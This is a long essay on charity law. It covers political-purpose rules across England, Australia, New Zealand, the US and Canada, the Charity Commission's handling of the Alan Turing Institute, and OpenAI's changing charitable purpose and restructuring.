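A charity can nevertheless own some or all of the shares in such a company, because the two are separate legal persons with separate purposes. The company trades for profit, and the charity spends its dividends on charitable work, much as it would spend rent from a building. Many British charities own shops or other businesses in this way, and a company that donates its profits to its parent charity can deduct the donation from its taxable profits. American law is stricter about private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. A foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a business's voting shares.

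The charity that owns 25% of the example developer would get $250 million of the $1 billion profit, which it could spend on schools or medical research.

The risk is that money moves the other way, from the charity to the company. Suppose the charity gave the developer $100 million to build data centres, and the company's value rose by the same amount. The charity's shares would gain $25 million and the investors' shares $75 million. Three-quarters of a charitable gift would have gone to private owners, unless the charity got something else for its money, such as free access for hospitals. If the charity owned the whole company, none of the increase would go to outside shareholders. Trustees whose charity owns only part of a company therefore need to lend or invest on terms a commercial investor would accept, and be ready to refuse the company's requests for help.

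## Amnesty, Aid/Watch and Greenpeace: political purposes

A charity for homeless people may decide that a change in the law would do more good than any hostel it could open. English law lets it campaign for that change, but refuses charitable status to an organisation set up mainly to change the law. The anti-vivisection society lost its claim to charitable status partly for this reason in 1947, and a case about Amnesty International gave the rule its modern form.

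### Amnesty's trust

Amnesty began in 1961 as an unincorporated association to secure respect for certain human rights around the world, according to *Case Comment* (1983), an article in the Canadian journal The Philanthropist. In 1977 it put the work it thought charitable into a separate trust. The trust's purposes were to help needy prisoners of conscience and their families, to try to secure the release of such prisoners, to abolish torture and inhuman or degrading punishment, and to research human rights. The Charity Commissioners refused to register the trust, and the trustees went to court.

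In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), Mr Justice Slade agreed with the Commissioners. He held that a trust is political if a direct and principal purpose is any of the following:

- to further the interests of a particular political party
- to change the law of the United Kingdom
- to change the law of a foreign country
- to reverse government policy, or particular official decisions, in the United Kingdom
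- to reverse government policy, or particular official decisions, in a foreign country

Freeing prisoners fell within the last of these, because a foreign government had jailed them and the trust would press it to reverse its decision. Slade thought the clause on ending torture was also political, because it would commit the trustees to seeking new laws abroad, and "degrading punishment" could cover the corporal and capital punishment that many countries' laws allowed.

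Slade gave two main reasons for the rule. The first came from Lord Parker, who had said in 1917 that a court "has no means of judging" whether a proposed change in the law would benefit the public. Slade thought this was even harder to judge for foreign laws, because a court would have to consider the effects in the other country and on Britain's relations with it. The second reason was that judges must treat the law as right while it stands and leave Parliament to decide whether to change it. Otherwise, Lord Wright had said in 1947, the law would "stultify itself".

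Slade accepted that many people thought Amnesty's work very valuable. Amnesty remained free to campaign, but without a charity's tax reliefs.

The trusts to help prisoners' families and to do research failed too, because a charity must have only charitable purposes. As an appeal judge in *In re Koeppler's Will Trusts* (1986), Slade said that the research trusts would have been charitable if they had stood alone, but that in Amnesty's deed they were "mere adjuncts" to the political aims. Amnesty later divided its British work between a registered charity and a company that is not a charity.

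### Campaigning as a means

Slade distinguished an organisation's purposes from the means it uses to pursue them. Trustees may use political means for a non-political purpose without making the trust political. He admitted that the distinction was "perhaps easier to state than to apply in practice", a remark the New Zealand judges later quoted.

A rough test is to ask what the organisation would do after Parliament passed the law it wanted. A homelessness charity would go back to running hostels, but a group that existed only to win the law would have nothing left to do. The Charity Commission lets charities campaign for or against a change in the law if the result would support their charitable purposes. Under its guidance, political activity must not become a charity's only continuing work, and a charity may never support a political party.

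In 2008 the High Court held that the Charities Act 2006 had not changed the rule against purposes that aim to change the law. The case concerned a league that wanted to ban performing animals. The Act might have seemed to reverse the Amnesty decision because it added the advancement of human rights to the list of charitable purposes.

The Human Dignity Trust helps people challenge laws that make gay sex a crime, which more than 70 countries had at the time. The Commission refused to register the trust, partly because it seemed to want to change foreign law. In *Human Dignity Trust v Charity Commission* (2014), the First-tier Tribunal allowed the trust's appeal. The trust supported court cases in countries whose constitutions or treaty commitments already protected rights such as privacy and dignity. A judge who strikes down a criminal law for breaching the constitution is enforcing that country's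 higher law, so the tribunal did not regard the trust as seeking a change in the law in Slade's sense.

Winning such a case has much the same practical effect as a repeal. But the tribunal's distinction answers Lord Parker's objection, because an English judge need not decide whether decriminalisation is a good idea if the foreign constitution has already settled the question. The decision does not bind other courts, and it would not help a group whose cause is not supported by a higher law.

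### Australia: the benefit of debate

Aid/Watch was an Australian group that monitored its government's foreign aid. It published research, criticised "boomerang aid" that went to Australian companies, and opposed a free trade agreement with the United States, but it gave nothing directly to poor people. The tax commissioner withdrew its charitable status in 2006. An appeal court upheld the withdrawal, finding that Aid/Watch's main aim was to influence the government.

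In *Aid/Watch Incorporated v Commissioner of Taxation* (2010), five of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia restored the group's charitable status. They reasoned that the elected government set up by the Australian constitution cannot work unless voters, politicians and officials talk to each other about politics. People who agitate for new laws are therefore doing something the legal system depends on, and a court can recognise this as a benefit without contradicting the law or deciding whether the agitators are right. The majority held that "the generation by lawful means of public debate" about how efficiently foreign aid relieves poverty was itself a charitable purpose.

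The majority in Aid/Watch did not decide whether debate about other government activities would also be charitable. The Australian parliament dealt with much of this in a 2013 statute. Promoting or opposing a change in the law is now a charitable purpose there if it furthers another charitable purpose. An organisation that exists to support or oppose a political party or candidate cannot be a charity.

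Justice Heydon, dissenting, thought the majority had misdescribed the group. Aid/Watch called itself an "activist and solidarity organisation" and pressed its own views without inviting replies. "It wanted obedience, not conversation," he wrote. The other dissenter, Justice Kiefel, agreed with the majority that there should be no automatic ban on political purposes, but she thought that merely asserting an opinion benefits nobody and that Aid/Watch had not shown that its opinions would improve the delivery of aid.

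Heydon was probably right about what Aid/Watch wanted, but that does not defeat the majority's argument. A barrister also wants to win, and a trial is still better for having a barrister on each side. The bigger weakness is that the argument covers almost any group. A group that spreads false claims about foreign aid also generates debate, and the majority said only that some purposes might fail because of their "particular ends and means".

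### New Zealand: ends, means and manner

In 2010, New Zealand's charity regulator refused to register Greenpeace as a charity because its objects included promoting disarmament and peace, and promoting laws and policies that would further its aims. Greenpeace offered to narrow "disarmament" to nuclear disarmament and the elimination of weapons of mass destruction. The Court of Appeal accepted the narrower aim as charitable, mainly because New Zealanders overwhelmingly agreed with it and a 1987 statute had already made the country nuclear-free.

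In *Re Greenpeace of New Zealand Incorporated* (2014), all five judges of the Supreme Court of New Zealand thought this reasoning was wrong, and three of them also abandoned the general rule against political purposes. These three noted that judges had used "political" to mean several different things, and that some campaigns for legal reform, such as those to update old statutes, plainly do good. They told decision-makers to consider instead the end a group advocates, the means it proposes for reaching that end, and the manner in which it promotes its cause. They gave no weight to popularity, because a test based on public agreement would exclude unpopular causes that deserve support.

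The majority still expected most campaigners to fail, and their reasoning on nuclear disarmament shows why. Nearly everyone would like a world without nuclear weapons, but people disagree about how to get there. The main treaty lets some countries keep their weapons and allows nuclear power, which Greenpeace wanted to abolish. These goals would require governments to change their policies, with consequences at home and abroad that no court could assess. The majority therefore doubted that Greenpeace could succeed, and sent its application back to the regulator.

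Kós (2020), then president of New Zealand's Court of Appeal, reported in the speech *Murky Waters, Muddled Thinking* that this prediction proved wrong. The regulator refused Greenpeace again, but a High Court judge held that its environmental advocacy was charitable. Greenpeace did not have to prove that each of its opinions was correct, because the environment benefits from having someone speak for it against competing interests. By then Greenpeace had dropped its aim of promoting peace and disarmament.

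Family First, a Christian group that defends the traditional family, registered as a charity in 2007, but the regulator removed it in 2013. The Court of Appeal sided with the group in 2020, treating support for marriage and the family as a public good. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Attorney-General v Family First New Zealand* (2022). It found that the group had "crossed the line between education and advocacy", as quoted in Newshub's *Family First charity status* (2022). It also found that the group's advocacy was not fair, balanced or respectful, according to Bhamidipati (2022), in *Family First does not qualify for charitable status, Supreme Court rules*. New Zealand no longer excludes political purposes automatically, but a group that argues only one side of a divided question can still fail to qualify as a charity.

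### Spending limits in America and Canada

American trust law has long been more generous toward political purposes than English law. The High Court of Australia quoted a standard summary, under which a gift to bring about a particular change in the law is charitable, whether the trustees persuade voters or lobby legislators directly. A gift to help a political party is not charitable.

American limits come mainly from the tax code's bans on election campaigning and on substantial lobbying. Because it was unclear how much lobbying was substantial, Congress created an optional scale in 1976. A charity that chooses the scale may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million, which is reached at $17 million of charitable spending. An AI policy group with $2 million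 of annual charitable spending could spend $250,000 on lobbying. Research that presents the facts fully and fairly does not count as lobbying, even if it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill.

In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying because Congress may decline to subsidise lobbying. It noted that a charity can set up a sister organisation to lobby with donations that are not tax-deductible. AI groups use this structure. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a separate Action Fund that lobbies and that co-sponsored a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

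Canada used to limit charities to political activity that was "ancillary and incidental", which the tax agency generally took to mean up to 10% of their resources. In 2018, in a case brought by the charity Canada Without Poverty, an Ontario judge ruled that the limit breached freedom of expression. Parliament changed the law that December. A charity may now spend all its resources on influencing public policy, as long as this furthers its charitable purpose and it does not support or oppose any party or candidate.

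The change removed the limit on activities but kept the same test for purposes. In 2002 a Canadian appeal court held that a Christian group pressing governments to end torture was political. Under the new law, such a group could campaign without limit, but only if it first established a purpose that the courts accept as charitable.

### Do the reasons for the rule hold up?

Critics of the English rule can point out that the House of Lords assessed a change in the law in 1947, when it decided that a ban on animal experiments would do more harm than good, although Lord Parker claimed that judges cannot make such assessments. Kós thinks it remarkable that a court would not say whether abolishing torture benefits the public.

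Defenders of the rule against political purposes can reply that torture is an easy case and that most campaigns are more like the dispute about disarmament. The Charity Commission treats the rule as partly an application of the ordinary requirement to prove public benefit. This is a good reason to turn down most campaigning groups, but it does not justify turning them all down without looking at the evidence, which was the New Zealand judges' point.

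The best argument for a blanket rule is that it is predictable. An English group that wants only to change the law knows before it applies that it will be refused. In New Zealand, Greenpeace waited about ten years from its first refusal to its victory in the High Court, and Family First's dispute lasted nine. Kós complained that regulators now have to police the way an organisation argues, using vague criteria that encourage repeated appeals.

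The argument that judges would be taking over Parliament's job is weaker, because members of Parliament could still vote against a bill that a registered group campaigns for. The argument that courts must assume the law is already right is weaker still, since Parliament amends the law every year.

The same argument is stronger when applied to money. Lord Wright pointed out in 1947 that tax exemption is a state subsidy. Under Gift Aid, a charitable campaign that receives £8 million from a donor can claim another £2 million of public money, so a wealthy person could make other taxpayers help pay for a political cause that those taxpayers oppose. The Australian answer is that both sides of a debate can qualify as charities. But one side may have richer donors and so receive a larger subsidy, because the subsidy grows with the size of the gift.

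Kós's most serious objection is that the rule favours the status quo. Judges have tried to apply it equally to both sides. In 1981 New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that a society defending the existing restrictions on abortion was political, just as a group seeking to relax them would have been. But people content with the law seldom need to set up an organisation to defend it.

Lord Porter, who dissented in the 1947 case, objected that the rule put form above substance. He could not accept that a campaign against slavery, or against sending boys up chimneys, stopped being charitable once its supporters asked for a law. Judges had trouble with the same distinction as early as 1867, when a Massachusetts court accepted a gift to promote the abolition of slavery but rejected a gift to promote votes for women because it was political.

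English law partly addresses this by allowing a charity for child workers to call for a new law as a means of helping them. That helps organisations that also do other work, but not a group that reasonably believes only a new law would work.

### A campaign to pause AI

Some campaigners against the dangers of AI are in that position. Suppose a new group wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful models until scientists can show that those models are safe. A company can delay its own work, but only governments can make every company stop.

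In England the group would fail to qualify as a charity, because its main purpose would be to change the law. It could not easily avoid this by describing its purpose as educating people about AI. In *Southwood v Attorney-General* (2000), two founders of an educational project argued for disarmament. The Court of Appeal said it was "in no position to determine" whether disarming unilaterally or bargaining from strength was the better way to achieve peace.

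Arguments about a pause in AI development have a similar structure. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but some people think one country should stop first, others want a treaty or licensing, and some developers say it is safest for careful companies to stay ahead. A New Zealand court could accept that preventing a catastrophe is good and still find that it cannot judge whether a pause is the right way to do it. A group campaigning for a pause might do better if it broke its claim into parts that evidence could settle, though it would still have to argue fairly.

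The group would have its best chance in Australia. Public safety is on the statutory list of charitable purposes there, so the group could qualify by campaigning for a law that would protect the public, without having to prove that a pause is the best policy. In the United States the group could be a charity if it kept its lobbying within the legal limits. It could spend the rest of its money explaining the dangers, as long as it did not urge people to support a particular bill.

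### A research body that advises on regulation

An institute that studies AI and recommends rules to governments is in a much stronger position than the pause group, even if it reaches the same conclusion. It could meet Slade's conditions for research trusts, and the Koeppler case shows that the subject can be political. In that case, the Court of Appeal held that a gift for conferences at which politicians, officials and academics discussed international problems was charitable. The conferences drew on the participants' expertise and were designed to encourage an exchange of views, like a university seminar.

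In *Better Public Media Trust v Attorney-General* (2023), a recent example of acceptable advocacy, the Court of Appeal of New Zealand ordered the trust's registration as a charity even though it is hardly neutral. The trust grew out of two campaigns, one against the commercialisation of public radio and the other to save a public television channel. It has more than 2,000 paying members and wants better funding for public media.

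The trust's conduct helped its case a great deal. When the government proposed to merge the public radio and television companies, the trust invited the minister to explain the plan and then put the opposition's spokeswoman on a panel with academics. It paid for a survey of 1,000 people, which found more support than opposition. Its report included contrary research by the Taxpayers' Union. The judges described its submissions to government as well researched and balanced.

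An AI policy institute could do all of this. It could publish its evidence, including evidence against licences, then recommend a licensing law and invite companies that oppose the law to reply. Its trustees would have more trouble if a donor had paid for the recommendation in advance. They would also need to be careful about money from AI companies, because research that mainly gives one company a commercial advantage provides a private benefit.

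### The example developer's licence law

The example developer is a company, so it is allowed to lobby for the licensing of AI developers. Asking whether a charity could do the same is a fair way to judge the developer's claim that it lobbies for the good of humanity.

A charity set up to protect people from dangerous technology could ask for a licensing law if its trustees reasonably believed licences would reduce the danger. It could not make passing the law its main purpose, or give money to candidates who promised to vote for it.

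The developer's case is different because the developer stands to gain. Suppose a licence would cost every company $20 million a year. That is about a third of 1% of the developer's $5.8 billion revenue, but twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. A law requiring the licence could protect the public and also protect the developer from competition. If a charity campaigned for that law on the developer's behalf, someone would have to ask whether the developer's gain was only a by-product.

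Motives are hard to prove, but the details of the proposal would be evidence of them. A developer that wants safety would have no reason to oppose an exemption for small companies whose models are too weak to be dangerous, and it should accept rules that are strictest for the most powerful models, including its own. If it wants every start-up to need a licence but resists outside testing of its own best model, its purpose looks more like private gain.

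### When a court declines to answer

An English judge would probably say that Parliament should decide whether society builds very powerful AI quickly, slowly or not at all. A group that wants a pause would then not qualify as a charity. Neither would a group formed to campaign against all regulation of AI, because English law treats campaigning to keep the law the same as campaigning to change it.

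An organisation that simply set out to build AGI would not be asking any government for anything, so the rule against political purposes would not apply to it. It would still fail because it could not prove that AGI would benefit the public, so neither the builders nor their opponents could be charities.

The result affects the two sides differently, even though it looks even-handed. A company can raise billions of dollars from investors without charitable status, whereas a campaign group depends on donations, which cost donors more without tax relief. The company can also carry on during the debate if no law restricts it.

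The difference is larger for a charity that uses powerful AI for an accepted purpose, such as finding new cancer drugs. A court would readily count the benefit of the drugs. Critics might say that the work also speeds up the development of dangerous systems, but a judge who followed the schools case might treat that harm as a political question and so leave it out of the assessment.

Judges could avoid part of this problem by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is a question of fact, and so is whether a safeguard prevents that. Courts hear expert evidence on equally technical matters in patent and medical negligence cases. How much risk people should accept in return for new medicines is a question of value, and an elected legislature has a better claim than a court to answer it.

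A court could apply a limit on acceptable risk if Parliament set one, but without it, even a judge who knew the exact risk would have no legal standard for deciding whether it was too high.

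## The Alan Turing Institute: supervising an AI research charity

Judges usually deal with a charity when it is new or when someone else claims its money. The Charity Commission supervises it the rest of the time. In 2025 the Commission looked into the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, after a minister had pressed the institute to concentrate on defence and some of its staff had complained about how its leaders were running it.

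### One purpose and a few large funders

The institute opened in 2015 and added AI to its work two years later. Its members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes government research funding. The Charity Commission's *Governing document*, the institute's entry on the public register, lists its single charitable object as furthering education in data science for the public benefit, particularly through research, sharing knowledge and public engagement. The object doesn't include any field in which data science is applied, so the institute's work on hearts, weather and defence must all qualify as education.

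The institute and its subsidiary received £49.0 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). Research councils gave £22.7 million, most of it from EPSRC, which has awarded the institute £100 million of core funding over five years. Another £14.4 million came through Turing Innovations, a company the institute owns, which receives the income from its defence and security partnership. The partners include the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5. Donations came to only £0.2 million.

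Each founder member may nominate one trustee, but the board makes the appointment. There must be at least as many independent trustees as nominated ones, and the chair, who is independent, has a casting vote. A funder would therefore struggle to outvote the rest of the board, but if it can withdraw its grant, it can influence the charity without votes.

### The minister's letter

An independent review had already found that the institute's governance was holding it back, as Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). At the end of 2024, 93 members of staff signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the leadership.

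In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that Kyle wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, and to have leaders with a suitable background. He acknowledged that the institute was independent, but said that its "current reliance on public funding" made value for money imperative. He promised to maintain research funding from defence and security for three years and to place more defence staff inside the institute. Longer-term funding might be reviewed the following year. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle's letter made further investment depend on "delivery of the vision" it set out. The institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" (quoted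 in Computer Weekly).

In November a government spokeswoman described Kyle's letter more gently, telling the House of Lords that he had written "proposing a set of changes" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

### The complaint and the compliance case

In August staff sent the Commission an anonymous complaint, saying they feared retaliation. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* summarised its eight points. Staff accused the leaders of misusing public funds, presiding over a "toxic internal culture" and failing to deliver the charity's mission. They said spending decisions lacked transparency, measurable outcomes and evidence of trustee oversight. They also feared that the government would withdraw the £100 million and that the institute would collapse. They said they had raised these concerns with Gurr and the other leaders, but nothing meaningful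 had followed.

The institute answered that it was going through a necessary reorganisation, and that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint had found no concerns. The complaint had gone to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees EPSRC. UKRI told Civil Society that it had passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team because the institute was an independent legal entity (*Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Although the minister had treated the institute's use of public money as his business, UKRI, which was responsible for the grant, left the institute to arrange the investigation of complaints against it.

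On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied publicly to Kyle. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025), they agreed to "step up" the defence work and called this their duty "at this time of national need". Work on health and the environment would continue where it could support "the government's missions" and the interests of private funders. The Stack reported that they had also set up a working group with government officials.

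Innes resigned less than two weeks later, saying the strategy she had come to carry out was nearly complete. By early September the Commission had opened a compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported. In a compliance case the Commission questions the trustees without opening a statutory inquiry, the formal investigation that gives it its strongest powers, such as suspending trustees. In October Gurr said a third party had investigated the allegations and found "no substance" in them, according to HR Grapevine's *‘No substance’* (2025), which noted that he had not named the investigator.

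The Commission closed the case in March 2026, giving the trustees formal advice but not opening a statutory inquiry. The outcome did not fully vindicate either side. A regulator has little reason to give formal advice to a board that has done everything well, but the Commission would probably have gone further if it had found serious misuse of money.

### Taking a funder's money and its advice

Trustees must use a charity's resources only for its purposes, and they must make the decisions themselves. They may accept government money and agree with government policy. But a charity cannot exist to carry out that policy, and trustees who followed a minister's instructions without deciding for themselves would be failing in their duty.

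The trustees can still properly consider the risk of losing a grant, because the institute cannot educate anyone if it runs out of money. In March 2025 the institute had £11.1 million of free reserves, enough for about seven months of operating costs. A board that defied its main funder on principle would have needed another source of money quickly.

The Turing trustees could fairly argue that their decision was within the range the Charity Commission leaves to trustees. The institute had a defence programme before Kyle wrote, and it had already decided to run fewer, larger projects. The trustees recorded the decisions to remove 78 projects in their report for the year to March 2025, which ended months before the letter arrived, although Computer Weekly attributed the removals to the letter. In April 2025 the chief scientist said that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward. This change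 followed an independent review and conditions set by EPSRC, so a funder had influenced the strategy well before the minister intervened.

The August reply is the best evidence against the trustees. They tied the continuation of health research to the government's missions and the wishes of funders, when they could have tied it to advancing education in data science. But tactful letters to ministers often read like this, and the board may have discussed the charity's purpose at length in private. A regulator would want the minutes and board papers to judge whether it did.

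Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* quotes the Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones, who did not think a focus on defence was "inherently problematic" but objected to using it as cover for wider failures at the institute.

### One sentence on public benefit

Every year trustees must report how they have carried out the charity's purposes for the public benefit, and whether they have taken account of the Commission's guidance. The Turing trustees confirmed in one sentence that they had "paid due regard" to the guidance, and they have to show the benefit in the rest of their report.

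Some of the case studies show quite well how the Institute's work furthers education. One describes Aardvark, a weather forecasting system that runs on a desktop computer. Its developers are working with meteorologists in Ghana and Senegal to introduce it. Another describes a small language model that answers health questions. The team published its code and two technical reports, so other researchers can learn from the work. The defence example is a tool that tricks malicious software into revealing what it would do to a power grid or a water plant. The trustees explain how this would protect the public, but not what anyone outside the project would learn from it. Their passage on the charity's purpose also doesn't explain how the new priorities further education.

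A bare confirmation seems to be common. For *The impact of the public benefit requirement in the Charities Act 2006*, Baker, Harris and colleagues (2012) interviewed 11 people with wide knowledge of charities and ran three workshops with trustees, chief officers and advisers. Most participants thought the requirement had had little effect so far, and that charities noticed it mainly when they registered and wrote their annual reports. Some charities complied with the letter of it and then put it aside. Some advisers did not take it very seriously because they saw no enforcement.

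This was a small study of informed opinion from the Act's first four years, so it cannot show how many charities report badly. It does include an example of the exercise working, in which an organisation reviewed its objects and realised that it had drifted from them by following a local council's environmental priorities. A research institute with a single dominant funder could benefit from asking whether it has drifted in the same way, provided that its trustees try to answer in writing.

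### Can defence research be education?

Defence AI is a useful subject to study, but secrecy makes it hard to meet Mr Justice Slade's condition that researchers plan to share what they learn.

Much of the work could pass the public benefit test. The institute is developing benchmarks for cyber risks to essential services, and it could publish them as it published the health model. It could also publish a general method and leave its partners to apply it to secret data. But findings that researchers may share only with GCHQ do not add to the knowledge that the public can use. They may make people safer, but that is not an educational benefit.

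Channelling the money through Turing Innovations does not remove the difficulty. The company looks weak as a source of funds, since it made a surplus of only £0.3 million on income of £14.4 million, though its costs may include work it buys from the institute, in which case it contributes more than the surplus suggests. If defence becomes the institute's central mission, the trustees will have to justify it as charitable work, not as a way of paying for something else.

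The institute could instead add a purpose. The Charities Act 2011 lists promoting the efficiency of the armed forces of the Crown as a charitable purpose, and judges had accepted gifts for the country's defence long before that. Secret research could serve this purpose without educating anyone. The institute's members would have to change its articles, with the Commission's consent, and the new purpose would not cover all of its work. GCHQ and MI5 are not armed forces, and another of the institute's strategic partners is a national defence laboratory in Singapore, a country whose forces do not belong to the Crown. Protecting a hospital's power supply from attack might fit better under the saving of lives.

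Some defence research would also raise the question of harm more directly than cyber security does. The government's 2025 defence review recommended AI partly because it would offer greater "lethality". Trustees who took on research meant to increase lethality could not call the deaths it caused an unforeseen side effect, although a court would probably be reluctant to question defence policy.

### Who judged the research

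The Commission did not decide whether the institute's research benefits the public. Its guidance explains why that question seldom comes up after registration. Once trustees have shown that a historic building is worth preserving, they do not have to prove its merit again every year, but they do have to make sure that the public benefits from its preservation. Likewise, the institute does not have to keep proving that education in data science is beneficial.

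The Commission sometimes decides whether a particular activity serves a charity's purposes. PAM Insight reported that it opened a case on the Jim Ratcliffe Foundation over a grant towards a ski clubhouse in Courchevel, and concluded that the foundation's activities did further its purposes. The Turing complaint, by contrast, mostly concerned management, spending and culture, and the Commission gave advice and closed the case. Civil Society's *Regulator ends intervention at international development charity* (2026) reports that it had done the same a month earlier in a case about workplace culture at World Vision UK.

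The Charity Commission was responsible for 171,112 charities in March 2026, according to its *Casework and registrations data*, so it cannot assess the science at each research institute. It also tells the public little about most of its cases. Its *Case concluding statements* page explains that it publishes its conclusions on cases short of an inquiry only in exceptional circumstances, and withdraws them after two years.

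The institute's main funder, UKRI, did assess the research. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published soon after the Commission closed its case, reports that an independent panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a "single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core. By November 2026, a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

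UKRI asked whether the institute served Britain's needs, which is a narrower test than public benefit in charity law. Better forecasts for farmers in Ghana are a public benefit under English charity law, but they would probably count for much less in a review that put national security first.

### The example developer under supervision

Suppose the example developer were a registered charity with no investors, and a defence ministry offered it a large contract. The Commission would expect the trustees to consider whether the work furthered the charity's purpose, to keep control of the decision and to report on it. If they did that, the Commission would not tell them whether to accept. The trustees could meet the yearly reporting duty with a few good examples from hospitals and schools, and readers might learn nothing about the 40 countries the service leaves out.

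The guidance on harm is more demanding. It advises trustees to identify and minimise the risks of harm to the public, and to make sure that any harm is "a minor consequence" of carrying out the purpose. Trustees whose own experts put the yearly chance of an accident killing a million people as high as 5% could hardly call that minor. However, the Commission says trustees "should" do this, which in its guidance means good practice that they may depart from for a good reason.

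## OpenAI's restructuring: a charitable purpose to benefit all of humanity

The charitable purpose of OpenAI's non-profit is to benefit all of humanity, which is much broader than the Alan Turing Institute's one narrow object. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to move control of its AI business from the non-profit to a company with investors. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had to decide whether to oppose the plan.

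### From funding research to benefiting humanity

OpenAI's founders set it up on 8 December 2015 as a Delaware corporation without shareholders. Their certificate of incorporation, attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's registry of charities, gives its specific purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". They wrote that this technology would benefit the public and that the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing it for anyone to use. They ruled out private gain and "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to these purposes. If OpenAI closed, anything left over would have to go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for a public purpose.

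The certificate does not mention AGI, safety or humanity. OpenAI mentioned safe AI and humanity when describing its activities on the registration form, but those words were not part of its legal purpose.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". By AGI it means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else achieve this. If a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter opposing the 2024 plan, quotes the Charter at length.

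By April 2020, when OpenAI filed an amended certificate, the Charter's mission had become its legal purpose. This made it much harder to check whether OpenAI was keeping to that purpose. Funding research is an activity that an accountant can verify, but ensuring that AGI benefits everyone is a result that nobody can check until AGI exists, and perhaps not even then. An English court would probably have accepted the 2015 purpose as ordinary research, provided that OpenAI shared its findings, but would probably have rejected the later one. The American tax authority granted OpenAI's tax exemption in November 2016, under the older wording.

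### The word "safely"

American charities must describe their mission on their annual tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's descriptions for each year. The table is based on his comparison.

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return; to help the world build "safe AI technology"; to share its plans openly |
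| 2018 | No longer includes sharing its plans openly |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | To build general-purpose AI, and to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", with nothing about safety or financial return |

The word "safely" lasted only two years, but OpenAI had mentioned safe AI in every return since 2016. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring.

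The new sentence repeats the purpose in the amended certificate, so there is a more innocent explanation than Willison's suggestion that OpenAI can now concentrate on making money. The non-profit still writes about AI that "safely benefits humanity" further down OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. The tax authority can use the mission line to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose, but the line doesn't change that purpose. The missing reference to financial return is probably more significant, because by the time Altman signed the filing, the company had ordinary shareholders who expected a return.

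### The capped-profit company

OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations, but decided in 2019 that it needed billions because its researchers had found that progress depended heavily on computing power. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier. To raise the money, OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and the non-profit controlled it through a manager it wholly owned.

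According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, investors' profits were capped, and anything above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the non-profit. An investor with $10 million in the company could therefore receive up to $1 billion. A return of that size is far above the interest a hospital charity pays a bank, and on any normal forecast no investor would have reached the cap. But OpenAI's leaders thought much larger profits were possible. Altman had said that a successful AGI company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", which he thought no group of investors should own.

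The company's operating agreement also put the mission ahead of profit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no rights to AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the non-profit to govern.

From then on, most of the charity's work took place inside the company. Donations fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020 and $4,433 in 2024. The non-profit listed GPT-3 among its own achievements in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, because it controlled the company that had made the model. At the end of 2024 it reported net assets of $14 million, mostly cash, with almost no value assigned to its control of one of the world's leading AI companies.

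### The plan to give up control

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business. The non-profit would hold shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in "health care, education, and science".

*Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates, argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI go well, and that building AGI was only one way of pursuing it. It quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". Control of the company let the non-profit's directors slow it down or stop it, whatever that cost investors. Under the restructuring plan, the new company's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and only shareholders could sue them for getting the balance wrong.

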